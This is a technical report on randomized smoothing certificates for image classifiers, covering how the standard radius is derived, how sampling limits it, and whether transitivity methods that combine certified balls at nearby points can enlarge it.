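# Enlarging randomized smoothing certificates with geometry and transitivity

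## What does a randomized smoothing certificate guarantee, and why can it be too small?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. It works for image classifiers of any size and design because it uses only the labels the classifier returns for many noisy copies of the input. From those labels one computes a distance within which the answer cannot change. This distance is often smaller than the true one, and much research tries to reduce the difference.

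Such proofs are needed because of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make a classifier err. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ within some small distance of x that receives a different label. In one of its illustrations, noise too faint for a person to notice makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Many training methods seemed to stop these attacks, but stronger attacks then broke most of them. A certificate avoids this cycle because it proves that the label is constant on a stated set around the input, whatever the attack.

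The set is usually a ball in the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

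Take any classifier f that returns one label for each input. This is the base classifier, and the set of all inputs to which it gives a particular label is that class's decision region. The smoothed classifier g answers a query x by adding Gaussian noise to it, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and returning the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

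The smoothed classifier centres an isotropic Gaussian at x, measures how much of its probability lies in each decision region of f, and returns the class whose region contains the most. A small change in x shifts the Gaussian only slightly, so these probabilities also change only slightly, even where f's predictions change abruptly.

Write p_A for the probability of the winning class at x and p_B for that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that g returns the same label at every point closer to x than

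R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same construction, but with smaller radii. This one is the standard radius. It also has a simpler, one-class form. The runner-up can never have more than 1 − p_A, and putting that value in place of p_B gives

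R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The one-class form never gives a larger radius than the two-class form, and it certifies nothing when p_A is one half or less. The two-class form can still certify a radius in that case. For example, it gives about 0.36σ when p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20.

The guarantee applies only to g, so f may remain as easy to fool as before. Even g's label is only guaranteed to be constant, and it may be wrong.

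### Deriving the radius

If the base classifier assigns a share p of the cloud around x to class A, how small can that share become when a fixed perturbation δ of length d shifts the cloud?

At a point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by the density of the original is exp((δ·(z − x) − d²/2)/σ²), which depends only on how far z lies along the direction of δ. The worst possible base classifier must give class A a share p of the original cloud, but gives it as little as possible of the moved one. It does this by assigning class A the points where the ratio is lowest, which are all the points behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst decision region for class A is therefore a half-space. Any other region with the same share can be made worse by swapping a piece beyond the boundary for a missing piece of equal original weight behind it, because this reduces the region's weight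 under the moved cloud. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests.

The rest is arithmetic in one dimension. For the half-space to hold a share p of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre by d towards the boundary leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) − d, and hence a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). No base classifier can do worse than that, so in every case

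Φ⁻¹(p at x + δ) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p at x) − d/σ.

The mirror-image argument gives an upper bound, with a plus sign in place of the minus sign. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) state both bounds as one comparison that holds for any fixed set of inputs and any two positions of the cloud.

This gives both forms of the radius. Class A keeps more than half of the cloud as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ is positive, which means d < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the probability of the runner-up, B, is also known, then in the worst case A's probability falls as fast as possible while B's rises as fast as possible. The two are equal when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ, and solving for d gives the two-class radius.

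Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) reach the same result in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* by bounding how steeply p can change at a single point. Among all base classifiers with a given p, the half-space again produces the steepest slope, and multiplying that slope by the derivative of σΦ⁻¹ gives exactly 1. The function σΦ⁻¹(p) is therefore 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than the distance the input moves. Applying Φ⁻¹ helps because a bound on the slope of p itself would cap the radius at a fixed multiple of σ, however confident the classifier, whereas σΦ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

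The standard radius is also 1-Lipschitz. In the one-class form, it equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the two-class form, it is half the difference of two 1-Lipschitz functions, so it changes by at most (d + d)/2 = d between points a distance d apart. For example, if an input has a standard radius of 0.8 for some class, a point 0.3 away has a radius for that class between 0.5 and 1.1. This limits how much any method can gain from an input's neighbours.

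### What "optimal" means here

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius R cannot be improved if p_A and p_B at x are all that is known about the base classifier. For any perturbation longer than R, in any direction, there is a base classifier with exactly those probabilities whose smoothed label changes. So no larger region containing the ball can be certified from these probabilities alone, whatever its shape. If the base classifier is linear, with a flat boundary between two classes, this worst case actually occurs and R equals the true distance to the boundary.

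The theorem thus covers a whole family of classifiers, while a user has only one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the certificate as a function of p alone. This "black-box" property lets the method work on any model without modification, but it is also why the certificate can be too small. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) define two certificates. The "perfect" certificate is the lowest probability that class A actually reaches within a given distance of x for the user's classifier. The "noise-based" certificate is the lowest probability it could reach under any classifier that responds identically to the noise at x. The difference between the two is the underestimation, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not prevent it from being large.

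Ettedgui and colleagues proved that, for cone-shaped decision boundaries and noise drawn uniformly from a ball, the gap between the certified and exact radius grows as the cone sharpens. For the sharpest cones, the gap approaches its maximum as the number of dimensions rises. In that limit the certificate is zero, even though no perturbation can change the prediction. Uniform noise never lands outside its ball, so the certificate has to allow for every outside point belonging to another class. Gaussian noise can land anywhere, and with an infinitely thin cone it would give p_A = 1 and an unlimited exact radius. The extreme case therefore does not carry over to Gaussian noise, although the dependence on curvature does.

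Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has the same restriction. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the probability of the right class rose when they widened the uniform noise slightly. They show that the certificate must understate the smoothed classifier's true robustness at these points, but not by how much.

### A slab, worked through

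Everything can be computed in a simple example with Gaussian noise and σ = 0.5. Class A occupies the slab of inputs whose first coordinate z₁ lies between −1 and 1, and a single other class fills the rest of space. The other coordinates don't affect the result, so the example is the same in any number of dimensions.

Suppose x is at the centre of the slab, where z₁ = 0. A noisy copy of x leaves the slab only if the noise moves the first coordinate by more than two standard deviations, so p_A = Φ(2) − Φ(−2) ≈ 0.954. Since Φ⁻¹(0.954) ≈ 1.69, the standard radius is 0.5 × 1.69 ≈ 0.845.

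The true distance is how far the input can move before the smoothed classifier changes its label. At z₁ = t, the slab holds a share Φ((1 − t)/0.5) − Φ((−1 − t)/0.5) of the cloud. At t = 1, the first term is exactly one half and the second is Φ(−4), or about 0.00003, so the share falls to one half slightly earlier, at roughly t = 0.99996. The smoothed label therefore stays the same to a distance of almost exactly 1.0, but the certificate guarantees it only to 0.845.

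The 0.155 is missing because the proof uses only p_A, which is 0.954 for both the slab and a half-space. About 4.6 per cent of the noisy copies leave the slab, half of them on each side. For the half-space, all 4.6 per cent leave on one side, and the boundary is only 0.845 from the centre. The proof has to hold for both, so it cannot certify a radius larger than 0.845.

The certified radius grows if we also know that inputs to the left of the slab belong to one class and those to the right to another. The runner-up's probability p_B then drops from 0.046 to about 0.023, and the two-class radius is 0.25 × (1.69 + 2.00) ≈ 0.92, although the smoothed boundary has hardly moved.

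With only one class outside the slab, the noise scale changes the picture as follows.

| Noise scale σ | p_A at the centre | Standard radius | Distance to the smoothed boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99994 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.475 | 0.933 |

At σ = 1.0 the certificate covers only about half of the true distance. The loss also depends on the position of x and is greatest in the middle of the slab. With σ = 0.5, a point at z₁ = 0.5 has p_A ≈ 0.840 and a standard radius of 0.497, against a true distance of just under 0.5. The certificate is almost exact there because the far side of the slab is three standard deviations away and hardly affects p_A, so the slab looks almost like a half-space.

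The last column of the table shows that smoothing also moves the decision boundary, an effect that is easy to confuse with a loose certificate. At σ = 1.0 the boundary has moved inwards from 1.0 to 0.933, and above about σ = 1.48 class A vanishes from the smoothed classifier. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that smoothing shrinks every bounded decision region once σ is large enough. They also computed standard radii for points on the axis of a cone in 25 dimensions. When the angle from axis to surface was 10 degrees, the radius was never more than 0.49 of the distance to the surface, while at 80 degrees it reached 0.84. The surface here is the base classifier's boundary. Because the smoothed classifier changes its label sooner, part of the shortfall is real and no better proof could remove it, so a fair test of a certificate compares it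 with the smoothed boundary.

### From the exact radius to the estimated one

We can calculate p_A for the slab, but for a neural network we have to estimate it by sampling. The exact radius is the standard radius computed from the true probabilities, and the estimated radius instead uses confidence bounds on those probabilities, estimated from samples.

The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first guesses the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the input. It then draws n = 100,000 fresh copies, counts how often the base classifier returns that class, and uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A by the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any sample size. If the bound is above one half, the procedure substitutes it for p_A in σΦ⁻¹(p_A) to get the certified radius. Otherwise it abstains. The proof that the smoothed label is constant within this radius is exact, but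 it assumes that p_A is at least as large as the bound. This assumption fails with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001. So for each input, there is at most a one in a thousand chance that the procedure returns a radius within which the smoothed label changes.

In the slab example, suppose 95,450 of 100,000 copies land in class A. The lower bound on p_A is about 0.952 and the estimated radius is about 0.835, only 0.01 below the exact one. If 955 of 1,000 copies landed in class A, the estimated radius would be about 0.74. So at the usual sample size of 100,000, sampling reduces the radius in this example far less than the worst-case assumption does.

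That changes when the classifier is very confident. Even if all n copies agree, the best lower bound is α^(1/n), and with n = 100,000 this caps the estimated radius at about 3.8σ. The cap applies even to a base classifier that returns the same label everywhere, whose exact radius is infinite. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call the result "waterfalls" because the share of certified images, plotted against the radius, declines gently and then drops to zero at the cap. Adding samples raises the cap very slowly and takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes the large number of samples as a limitation of the method.

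The two-class radius requires several bounds to hold at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the failure probability α must therefore be divided among all the classes, which loosens every bound when there are a thousand classes. They found that earlier work had divided α between only the top two classes, which is an error because the sample itself determines which two those are. They instead pool the unlikely classes into a few groups, so that α is divided fewer ways. A method may therefore report larger radii because it uses better statistics of this kind, or because it makes a statistical mistake, rather than because it uses better geometry.

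The usual summary over a test set is certified accuracy at radius R, the share of inputs that are classified correctly with a certified radius of at least R. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported 49 per cent at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0, 19 per cent at 2.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0, choosing the best σ for each radius. A large σ permits large radii but obscures the images, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67 to 44 per cent as σ rose from 0.25 to 1.0. Salman and colleagues later raised certified accuracy to 56 per cent at radius 0.5 and 28 per cent at 2.0 by training a better base classifier, without changing the formula for the radius. Enlarging the certificate, by contrast, proves more about the same classifier.

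It is hard to say how large such gains could be on real networks. Delattre and colleagues point to a persistent gap between certified accuracy and the accuracy that smoothed classifiers keep under actual attacks. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no other attack would succeed, so the gap is at best an upper estimate of what a better certificate could recover.

Any improvement must use information beyond the class probabilities at x. The most obvious source is the same probabilities at nearby points, whose certified balls can be joined to the input's own where they overlap. Another is the range of valid inputs, since pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and many noisy copies of an image fall outside them. One can discard those copies, take the vote over the rest and still use the standard formula for the resulting classifier. Khilji and colleagues prove this for any fixed set of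 retained inputs that is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the range of valid pixel values does. If the retained set is not convex, the same step can certify too large a ball. One can also measure the slope of p_A at x. The slope is zero at the centre of the slab but would be about 0.19 per unit of distance for the worst-case half-space, so this measurement rules out the half-space. The certified region could also have a different shape, since the label never changes along the slab and a ball describes the safe region poorly. Finally, the noise could differ from one input to the next. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) found that the σ with the largest certified radius varies widely among CIFAR-10 images, although the half-space argument above assumes the same σ at x and at every point it is compared with.

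## How does transitivity enlarge a certificate?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, compute standard radii at points near the input and combine the resulting balls into a larger certified region. Their approach, Geometrically-Informed Certified Robustness, works on an already trained network, and its simplest version needs only the usual votes on noisy copies.

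The input x₁ has standard radius r₁. Two nearby points, x₂ and x₃, have radii r₂ and r₃ and lie at distances d₂ and d₃ from x₁.

### Overlapping balls share a label

Suppose the certified balls of a smoothed classifier g around x₁ and x₂ share a point z. Every point in either ball then has the label g(z), so the union of the two balls is a certified set. This argument, called transitivity, doesn't depend on the noise, the number of dimensions or the shape of the sets. A third certified ball that overlaps either of the first two joins the union in the same way.

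Both balls must belong to the same smoothed classifier, with the same base classifier and the same σ, because otherwise g(z) would stand for two different labels. The balls must also overlap, with their centres closer together than r₁ + r₂. It isn't enough for x₁ and x₂ to have the same label, since a strip of another class could run between them. If the radii are estimated, each ball has a small probability of being wrong, and these probabilities add up.

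A union of balls is awkward to report, so Cullen and colleagues reduce it to one number, the distance from x₁ to the nearest point on the union's boundary. This is the radius of the largest ball centred on x₁ that fits inside the union. Every point on the original ball's surface is equally far from x₁, so a second ball that sticks out on one side adds volume to the certified set without increasing the radius. The radius grows only if the added balls cover the whole surface of the original one.

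Cullen and colleagues describe this number as the distance to the nearest adversarial example and assume that an attack becomes harder in proportion to it. Four of the five authors later revised both ideas in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025). *Position* points out that the certified input may itself be an adversarial example, in which case the nearest different label may be the right one. It also argues that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to guide the search for an adversarial example, so a larger radius does not necessarily make an attack harder.

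### Single transitivity: one ball around another

The simplest way to cover the whole surface of the ball at x₁ is with one larger ball whose centre is somewhere else. Take any point y at distance t from x₁. By the triangle inequality, y is at most d₂ + t from x₂, so it lies inside the ball at x₂ whenever d₂ + t is less than r₂. Every point closer to x₁ than

r′ = r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖

therefore has the certified label. In two dimensions the picture is a small circle inside a larger one, off centre, so that the gap between them is narrowest on the side facing away from x₂. A straight line from x₂ through x₁ meets the large circle at that narrowest place, exactly r′ from x₁. The ball at x₂ therefore cannot give a larger radius by itself.

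The lemma in the paper requires the ball at x₂ to contain the ball at x₁. That happens exactly when d₂ + r₁ ≤ r₂, which is the same as r′ ≥ r₁, so in practice one only has to compare the two radii. Certifying x₁ then becomes an optimisation problem:

r′ = the maximum of r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖ over all x₂ in [0, 1]ᵈ,

where [0, 1]ᵈ is the set of valid images with d pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Choosing x₂ = x₁ gives back r₁, so the maximum is never smaller than the standard radius. Nor does the search have to find the maximum, because any x₂ with r′ > r₁ already gives a better certificate.

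Suppose that r₁ = 0.50 and that the sampling procedure returns r₂ = 0.62 at a point 0.10 away. Then r′ = 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52, which is larger than r₁. If the procedure had returned 0.60, r′ would have been 0.50, the same as r₁. The certificate improves only if the radius grows by more than the distance moved, which the exact standard radius cannot do because it is 1-Lipschitz.

### Double transitivity: a second ball on the far side

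After single transitivity, the certificate at x₁ has one weak point. The large sphere comes within r′ of x₁ at a single place, directly opposite x₂, and is further away everywhere else. A second ball that covers this place lets the radius grow. By symmetry, Cullen and colleagues put its centre on the line through x₂ and x₁, on the far side of x₁:

x₃(s) = x₁ + s r′ (x₁ − x₂)/‖x₁ − x₂‖, with s between 0 and 1.

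The point x₃ lies a fraction s of the way from x₁ to the weak point, so d₃ = s r′. In two dimensions, we now have two overlapping circles, with x₁ on the line between their centres. The circles cross at two points, one on each side of the line and both at the same distance from x₁. In three dimensions, the circles become spheres, which cross in a circle around the line.

To find the distance to the crossing, place x₁ at the origin and let u be the position along the line, counted as positive towards x₂. A point at distance ρ from x₁ lies on the sphere around x₂ if

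ρ² − 2d₂u + d₂² = r₂²,

and on the sphere around x₃ if

ρ² + 2d₃u + d₃² = r₃².

At the crossing both equations hold. Multiplying the first by d₃ and the second by d₂ and adding them makes the terms in u cancel, which leaves

r″² = [d₂(r₃² − d₃²) + d₃(r₂² − d₂²)]/(d₂ + d₃).

No exposed point of the union is closer to x₁ than the crossing is. On the sphere around x₂, the first equation gives ρ² = r₂² − d₂² + 2d₂u, which increases towards x₂. The part of that sphere outside the other ball lies on the x₂ side of the crossing, so its nearest point to x₁ is at the crossing. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the sphere around x₃.

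The formula is a weighted average of r₂² − d₂² and r₃² − d₃², the squared distances from x₁ to the first and second spheres, measured at right angles to the line. So r″ always lies between the two distances, and the ball whose centre is closer to x₁ has the greater weight.

In the numerical example, r₂ = 0.62 and d₂ = 0.10. Suppose that a point 0.10 away on the other side has r₃ = 0.55. The squared sideways distances are 0.374 and 0.293, their average is 0.333, and r″ is about 0.58. Single transitivity raised the radius from 0.50 to 0.52, and the second ball adds about another 0.06. It helps even though r₃ is smaller than r₂, because it only has to cover the region around the weak point.

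But the second ball depends on the first. If the first search finds nothing better than x₁ itself, then d₂ = 0 and the formula gives r″ = r₂ = r₁, whatever r₃ is.

Cullen and colleagues maximise r″ over s, so they search only a line segment instead of the whole input space. They prove that a centre on this line gives the largest radius possible with three points, provided that no other ball contains the ball at x₃. They don't check this condition, which would require searching every valid image. The radius may therefore not be the largest possible, but the certificate is valid for any s at which the two balls overlap.

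### Why the method stops at two extra balls

After the second extra ball, the radius stays at r″ until new balls cover the whole crossing, because every point of the crossing is r″ from x₁. In two dimensions the crossing is two points, so two more balls would be needed. In three dimensions it is a circle, and in d dimensions it is a sphere of dimension d − 2.

The paper argues that the number of balls this takes grows exponentially with d. It compares the problem to the kissing number, which is the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The kissing number is 6 in two dimensions, 12 in three, 240 in eight and 196,560 in 24. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The paper treats the kissing number as a considerable underestimate because covering a surface takes more spheres than fitting separate ones around it.

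They add that the extra gain would be trivial, estimating that the radius would go from √(a² + b²) to √(a² + 9b²), where a is the single-transitivity radius and b the radius of the crossing. This is a less convincing reason to stop than the number of balls, since with a = b the second expression is more than twice the first.

### Searching for the centres

Cullen and colleagues find x₂ by gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases r′ fastest. Each of the M iterations goes as follows.

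1. Draw N noisy copies of the current x₂, count the base classifier's votes, and compute confidence bounds on the probabilities of the two leading classes.
2. Put these bounds into the two-class formula to get r₂.
3. If the winning class is the right one, compute r′ = r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖ and keep it if it is the largest so far.
4. Move x₂ a distance γ along the gradient of r′. If the winning class is the wrong one, move the opposite way, to bring x₂ back towards the right class.

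The "right" class here is the image's true label, which the pseudocode takes as an input. This does no harm in a test of certified accuracy, where misclassified images count as failures anyway. In deployment the true label isn't available, so a system would have to use the smoothed classifier's label at x₁ instead.

The confidence bounds come from a 1965 method by Leo Goodman that covers all the classes at once. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, calculating them took more than 95 per cent of the computing time for some images, because many classes had received almost no votes. All classes with fewer than five votes were therefore merged into one, which made the radii slightly smaller.

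The step length γ comes from a rule that Jonathan Barzilai and Jonathan Borwein published in 1988. It estimates how sharply a function curves from the two most recent positions alone. Write s for the last change in position and q for the change in the gradient that came with it. Emiola (2022), in *Q-linear Convergence of Distributed Optimization with Barzilai-Borwein Step Sizes*, gives the two versions of the rule, for a function to be minimised, as

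γ = (s·s)/(s·q) or γ = (s·q)/(q·q).

If the gradient has changed a lot over a short distance, the function curves sharply and the next step is short. For a parabola in one dimension the two versions agree, and the next step lands exactly on the minimum. Emiola proves convergence when the gradients are exact and the function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The search for x₂ meets neither condition, so the rule is only a heuristic here. A badly chosen step slows the search or makes it miss a better point, but it doesn't make the geometry of the certificate wrong.

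The rule needs two earlier positions, so the first step length has to be set by hand. Cullen and colleagues tried a range of values and used 0.01 in all experiments.

### Two estimates of the gradient

The gradient is difficult to obtain because the radius depends on p_A, which in practice is a share of votes. A very small movement of x₂ changes almost no votes, so differentiating the vote count gives zero. Cullen and colleagues try two ways around this, which they call "Full" and "Approximate".

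"Full" replaces the vote with something smooth. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known way of drawing a class at random. If a network gives class i the probability πᵢ, one draws an independent number gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) for each class, with uᵢ uniform between 0 and 1, and picks the class with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ. This selects each class with exactly its own probability. Picking the largest value is still an abrupt operation, so they replace it with weights

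yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ)/Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

which change smoothly with the network's output. The temperature τ controls the compromise. At a low temperature almost all the weight goes to one class, as in a real vote, but the gradients vary a great deal from one draw to the next. At a high temperature they are steadier, but the weights resemble a vote less and less.

With the weights in place, ordinary backpropagation through the network gives a gradient. This requires access to the base classifier's internals, which randomized smoothing otherwise doesn't need. The random draw also changes the classifier. A network that gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 always votes for the first under the usual rule, but only 60 per cent of the time under the random draw. In the paper's pseudocode, "Full" computes its radius from a vote count that uses the Gumbel-Softmax. That radius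 is still a valid certificate, but for the smoothed version of a classifier that picks its labels partly at random.

"Approximate" needs only the votes. Moving x₂ shifts the Gaussian cloud, and the derivative of the Gaussian density with respect to its centre has a simple formula. For N noisy copies zᵢ of x₂, it leads to

∇p_A ≈ (1/(Nσ²)) Σ (zᵢ − x₂), summed over the copies that vote for class A.

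So the gradient points from the input towards the average position of the copies that voted for A. In the slab example, if x₂ is to the right of the centre, more copies fall outside the slab on its right than on its left. The copies still inside lie to the left of x₂ on average, so the estimate points back towards the centre.

The names are a little misleading, because the average in "Approximate" has exactly the right expected value and its only error is sampling noise, while "Full" differentiates a smooth substitute for the vote. But the sampling noise in "Approximate" is large. Jang and colleagues describe estimators of this type as unbiased but slow to converge, with a variance that grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Cullen and colleagues describe a Tiny-ImageNet image as 60 by 60 pixels in three colours, or 10,800 numbers. For an image of that size, with 1,000 noisy copies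 and p_A = 0.8, the formula gives a random error in the estimated gradient about ten times as long as the steepest gradient that any base classifier could produce, so most of each step goes in a random direction.

This noise made the results worse for double transitivity, so both variants use automatic differentiation for the second ball. As a result, only the search for the first ball works without access to the network's internals.

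### The reported gains

The experiments used the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The base classifier was always a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained on images with one random draw of noise added to each. The experiments used 1,500 noisy copies to estimate each set of probabilities on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny-ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues had used 100,000. The baseline for the resulting radii was the standard two-class radius.

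In the main result, the method enlarged the certificates of more than 80 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet images, by about 5 per cent on average. The 5 per cent is a share of the original radius at σ = 0.5, so a radius of 0.5 becomes about 0.525. These figures cover three variants: single transitivity, double transitivity and the boundary treatment, which enlarges the single-transitivity radius further by ignoring perturbed images outside the valid range.

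The median gain rose almost in proportion to σ. Cullen and colleagues chose the median because a very small original radius can produce an enormous percentage gain. They attribute the trend to noise bringing the probabilities of the two leading classes closer together, since a runner-up with a substantial share of the votes gives the search more information about which way to move. They offer the same explanation for the larger relative gains on Tiny-ImageNet, where the network was least accurate. By this reasoning, images with large radii should gain least, but on MNIST with σ = 0.5 they did not. Cullen and colleagues attribute this exception to the slope of Φ⁻¹ becoming infinite as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

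The variants compared as follows.

| Images | How often the method helped | "Full" against "Approximate" |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Below σ = 0.5, no variant improved most images | Similar, especially at σ = 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Most images improved, even at low σ | "Full" better at σ = 0.5, similar at σ = 1.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | More than 80 per cent improved | "Full" clearly better |

Double transitivity and the boundary treatment both start from the single-transitivity result, so single transitivity gives the best certificate only where neither improves on it. The boundary treatment did better as σ and the radii increased. "Approximate" produced consistently larger certificates than "Full" only on MNIST, and it was more sensitive to the first step length. On CIFAR-10, its results worsened when that length exceeded 0.01, while "Full" worked with values up to 0.1. The two differ little in the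 plots of certified accuracy because those plots show the best variant for each.

Another experiment used CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method that rewards large certified radii during training. According to Cullen and colleagues, MACER alone increases the average radius by 10 to 20 per cent. Transitivity then added about 4 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase in the radius, but its conclusion describes it as an increase in the share of images certified at a given radius. The conclusion must be right, because percentage points make sense only for a share, and the accompanying plot shows that share. Cullen and colleagues suggest that MACER also smooths the classifier around each image, so that neighbouring points can enlarge the certificate more. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues,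 2023) later reported that MACER made training take 40 times as long on their system.

The same later paper objects to judging certificates by averages over a test set, because an average doesn't show which inputs benefit, and an attacker may care about only one of them. This objection also applies to the 5 per cent, which could come from a small gain on most images or a large gain on a few.

None of the results have error bars. In the conference version's checklist, Cullen and colleagues say the error is negligible because they calculated every figure from more than 1,000 samples. That may be true of an average over images, but it doesn't account for the error in each image's radius. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, drawing 1,000 new noisy copies typically changes the estimated radius by about 0.024, which is as much as the average gain.

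The researchers tested only perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm, although they expect the principle to hold for other norms. Single transitivity carries over because it uses only the triangle inequality, but the formula for two balls is specific to Euclidean distance and would need a new derivation. They would also like to see tests with a wider range of training methods. Better certificates could obstruct some beneficial uses of adversarial examples, such as disguising an author's writing style to protect their privacy, though the researchers consider this a minor drawback.

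The limitation they discuss most is computation time. Each of the M steps needs its own N noisy copies, so certifying one image takes about M times as much computation as the standard method. In their timings, the slowdown ranged from eightfold to more than sixtyfold. They suggest using fewer copies during the search, or reusing copies from one step to the next. Even without these changes, they consider the slowdown acceptable, particularly where a person reviews each decision.

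## Can a nearby point's ball certify more than the input's own?

If we knew every class probability exactly, one nearby ball could never enlarge a certificate, and two could enlarge it only slightly. A larger gain would be possible with a huge number of balls, but for an ordinary image that would be far more than any computer could handle. So geometry alone probably doesn't explain most of the 5 per cent gain that Cullen and colleagues reported for transitivity. Sampling error is a likelier explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it.

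### One ball

The limit on a single ball follows from the 1-Lipschitz property, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to be certifiable, restates for base classifiers of any kind, however irregular:

r₂ ≤ r₁ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖, and so r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖ ≤ r₁.

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the single-transitivity radius. It can equal the exact radius at x₁ but never exceed it.

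With exact radii, the ball at x₂ can contain the ball at x₁ only if the two spheres touch at a point. That happens when class A's decision region is a half-space and x₂ is directly behind x₁ as seen from the boundary. All the balls along that line touch the boundary at the same point, so none of them extends the certificate toward the boundary.

For other classifiers, moving away from x₁ usually gives a smaller certificate. In the slab example with σ = 0.5, a point at z₁ = 0.5 has an exact radius of 0.497. Moving to z₁ = 0.25 raises the radius to 0.727, but subtracting the distance moved, 0.25, leaves a transitivity certificate of only 0.477. Moving to the centre gives 0.845 − 0.5 = 0.345.

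In the previous section's example, r₁ = 0.50 and r₂ = 0.62, and the points are 0.10 apart. These radii can't both be exact, because if 0.62 is valid at x₂, the exact radius at x₁ is at least 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52. The search therefore showed that the sample at x₁ gave a low estimate, but it didn't find a larger guarantee than the exact one at x₁.

The probability at x₂ still rules out some base classifiers that the probability at x₁ allows. Transitivity loses this information because it computes each ball from the worst case for one probability alone.

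With estimated radii, single transitivity can still recover some of the margin that the confidence bound subtracts at x₁, but the margin is usually larger at x₂. For a half-space with σ = 0.5, 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, a point x₁ with p_A = 0.8 has an exact radius of 0.42 and a typical estimate of 0.35. A point x₂ that is 0.22 further from the boundary has p_A = 0.9 and a typical estimate of 0.56, which leaves 0.34 after subtracting the distance between the points. So even in the most favourable geometry, a search gains only when sampling luck is better at x₂ than at x₁.

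### Two balls on opposite sides

Double transitivity needs a different argument, because the second ball covers the weak point of the first. The Lipschitz property limits each ball separately, but smoothing also limits how large both can be at once. The argument below is original to this report. It uses the one-class radius and starts with two balls of equal radius r₂, centred a distance d from x₁ on opposite sides. The double-transitivity formula then becomes r″ = √(r₂² − d²).

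Let q be the probability that a noisy copy gets some label other than A, so that q = 1 − Φ(r/σ). Consider a point at position u along the line through the three centres, measured from x₁ towards x₂. At that point, the density of the noise cloud around x₂ is exp((du − d²/2)/σ²) times the density of the cloud around x₁. For x₃ the factor is the same with −du in place of du. The average of the two factors is

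e^(−d²/2σ²) cosh(du/σ²),

and since cosh is never less than 1, the average is at least e^(−d²/2σ²) everywhere. Summing over all the points where the base classifier doesn't return A shows that the values of q at x₂ and x₃ average at least e^(−d²/2σ²) times the value at x₁.

For r″ to reach r₁, r₂² would have to be at least r₁² + d². Suppose it were exactly that. The normal density at r₂/σ would then be e^(−d²/2σ²) times the density at r₁/σ. But q is the tail probability beyond r/σ, and it shrinks faster than the density. The ratio of tail to density is called the Mills ratio, and Gasull and Utzet (2013) proved in *Gaussian Mills ratio is completely monotone* that its derivatives alternate in sign, which implies that the ratio itself decreases. So q at x₂ would be smaller than the minimum just derived, which is impossible. A larger r₂ would make q smaller still. Therefore

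r₂² − d² < r₁²,

and two equal balls always give a smaller radius than the input's own ball.

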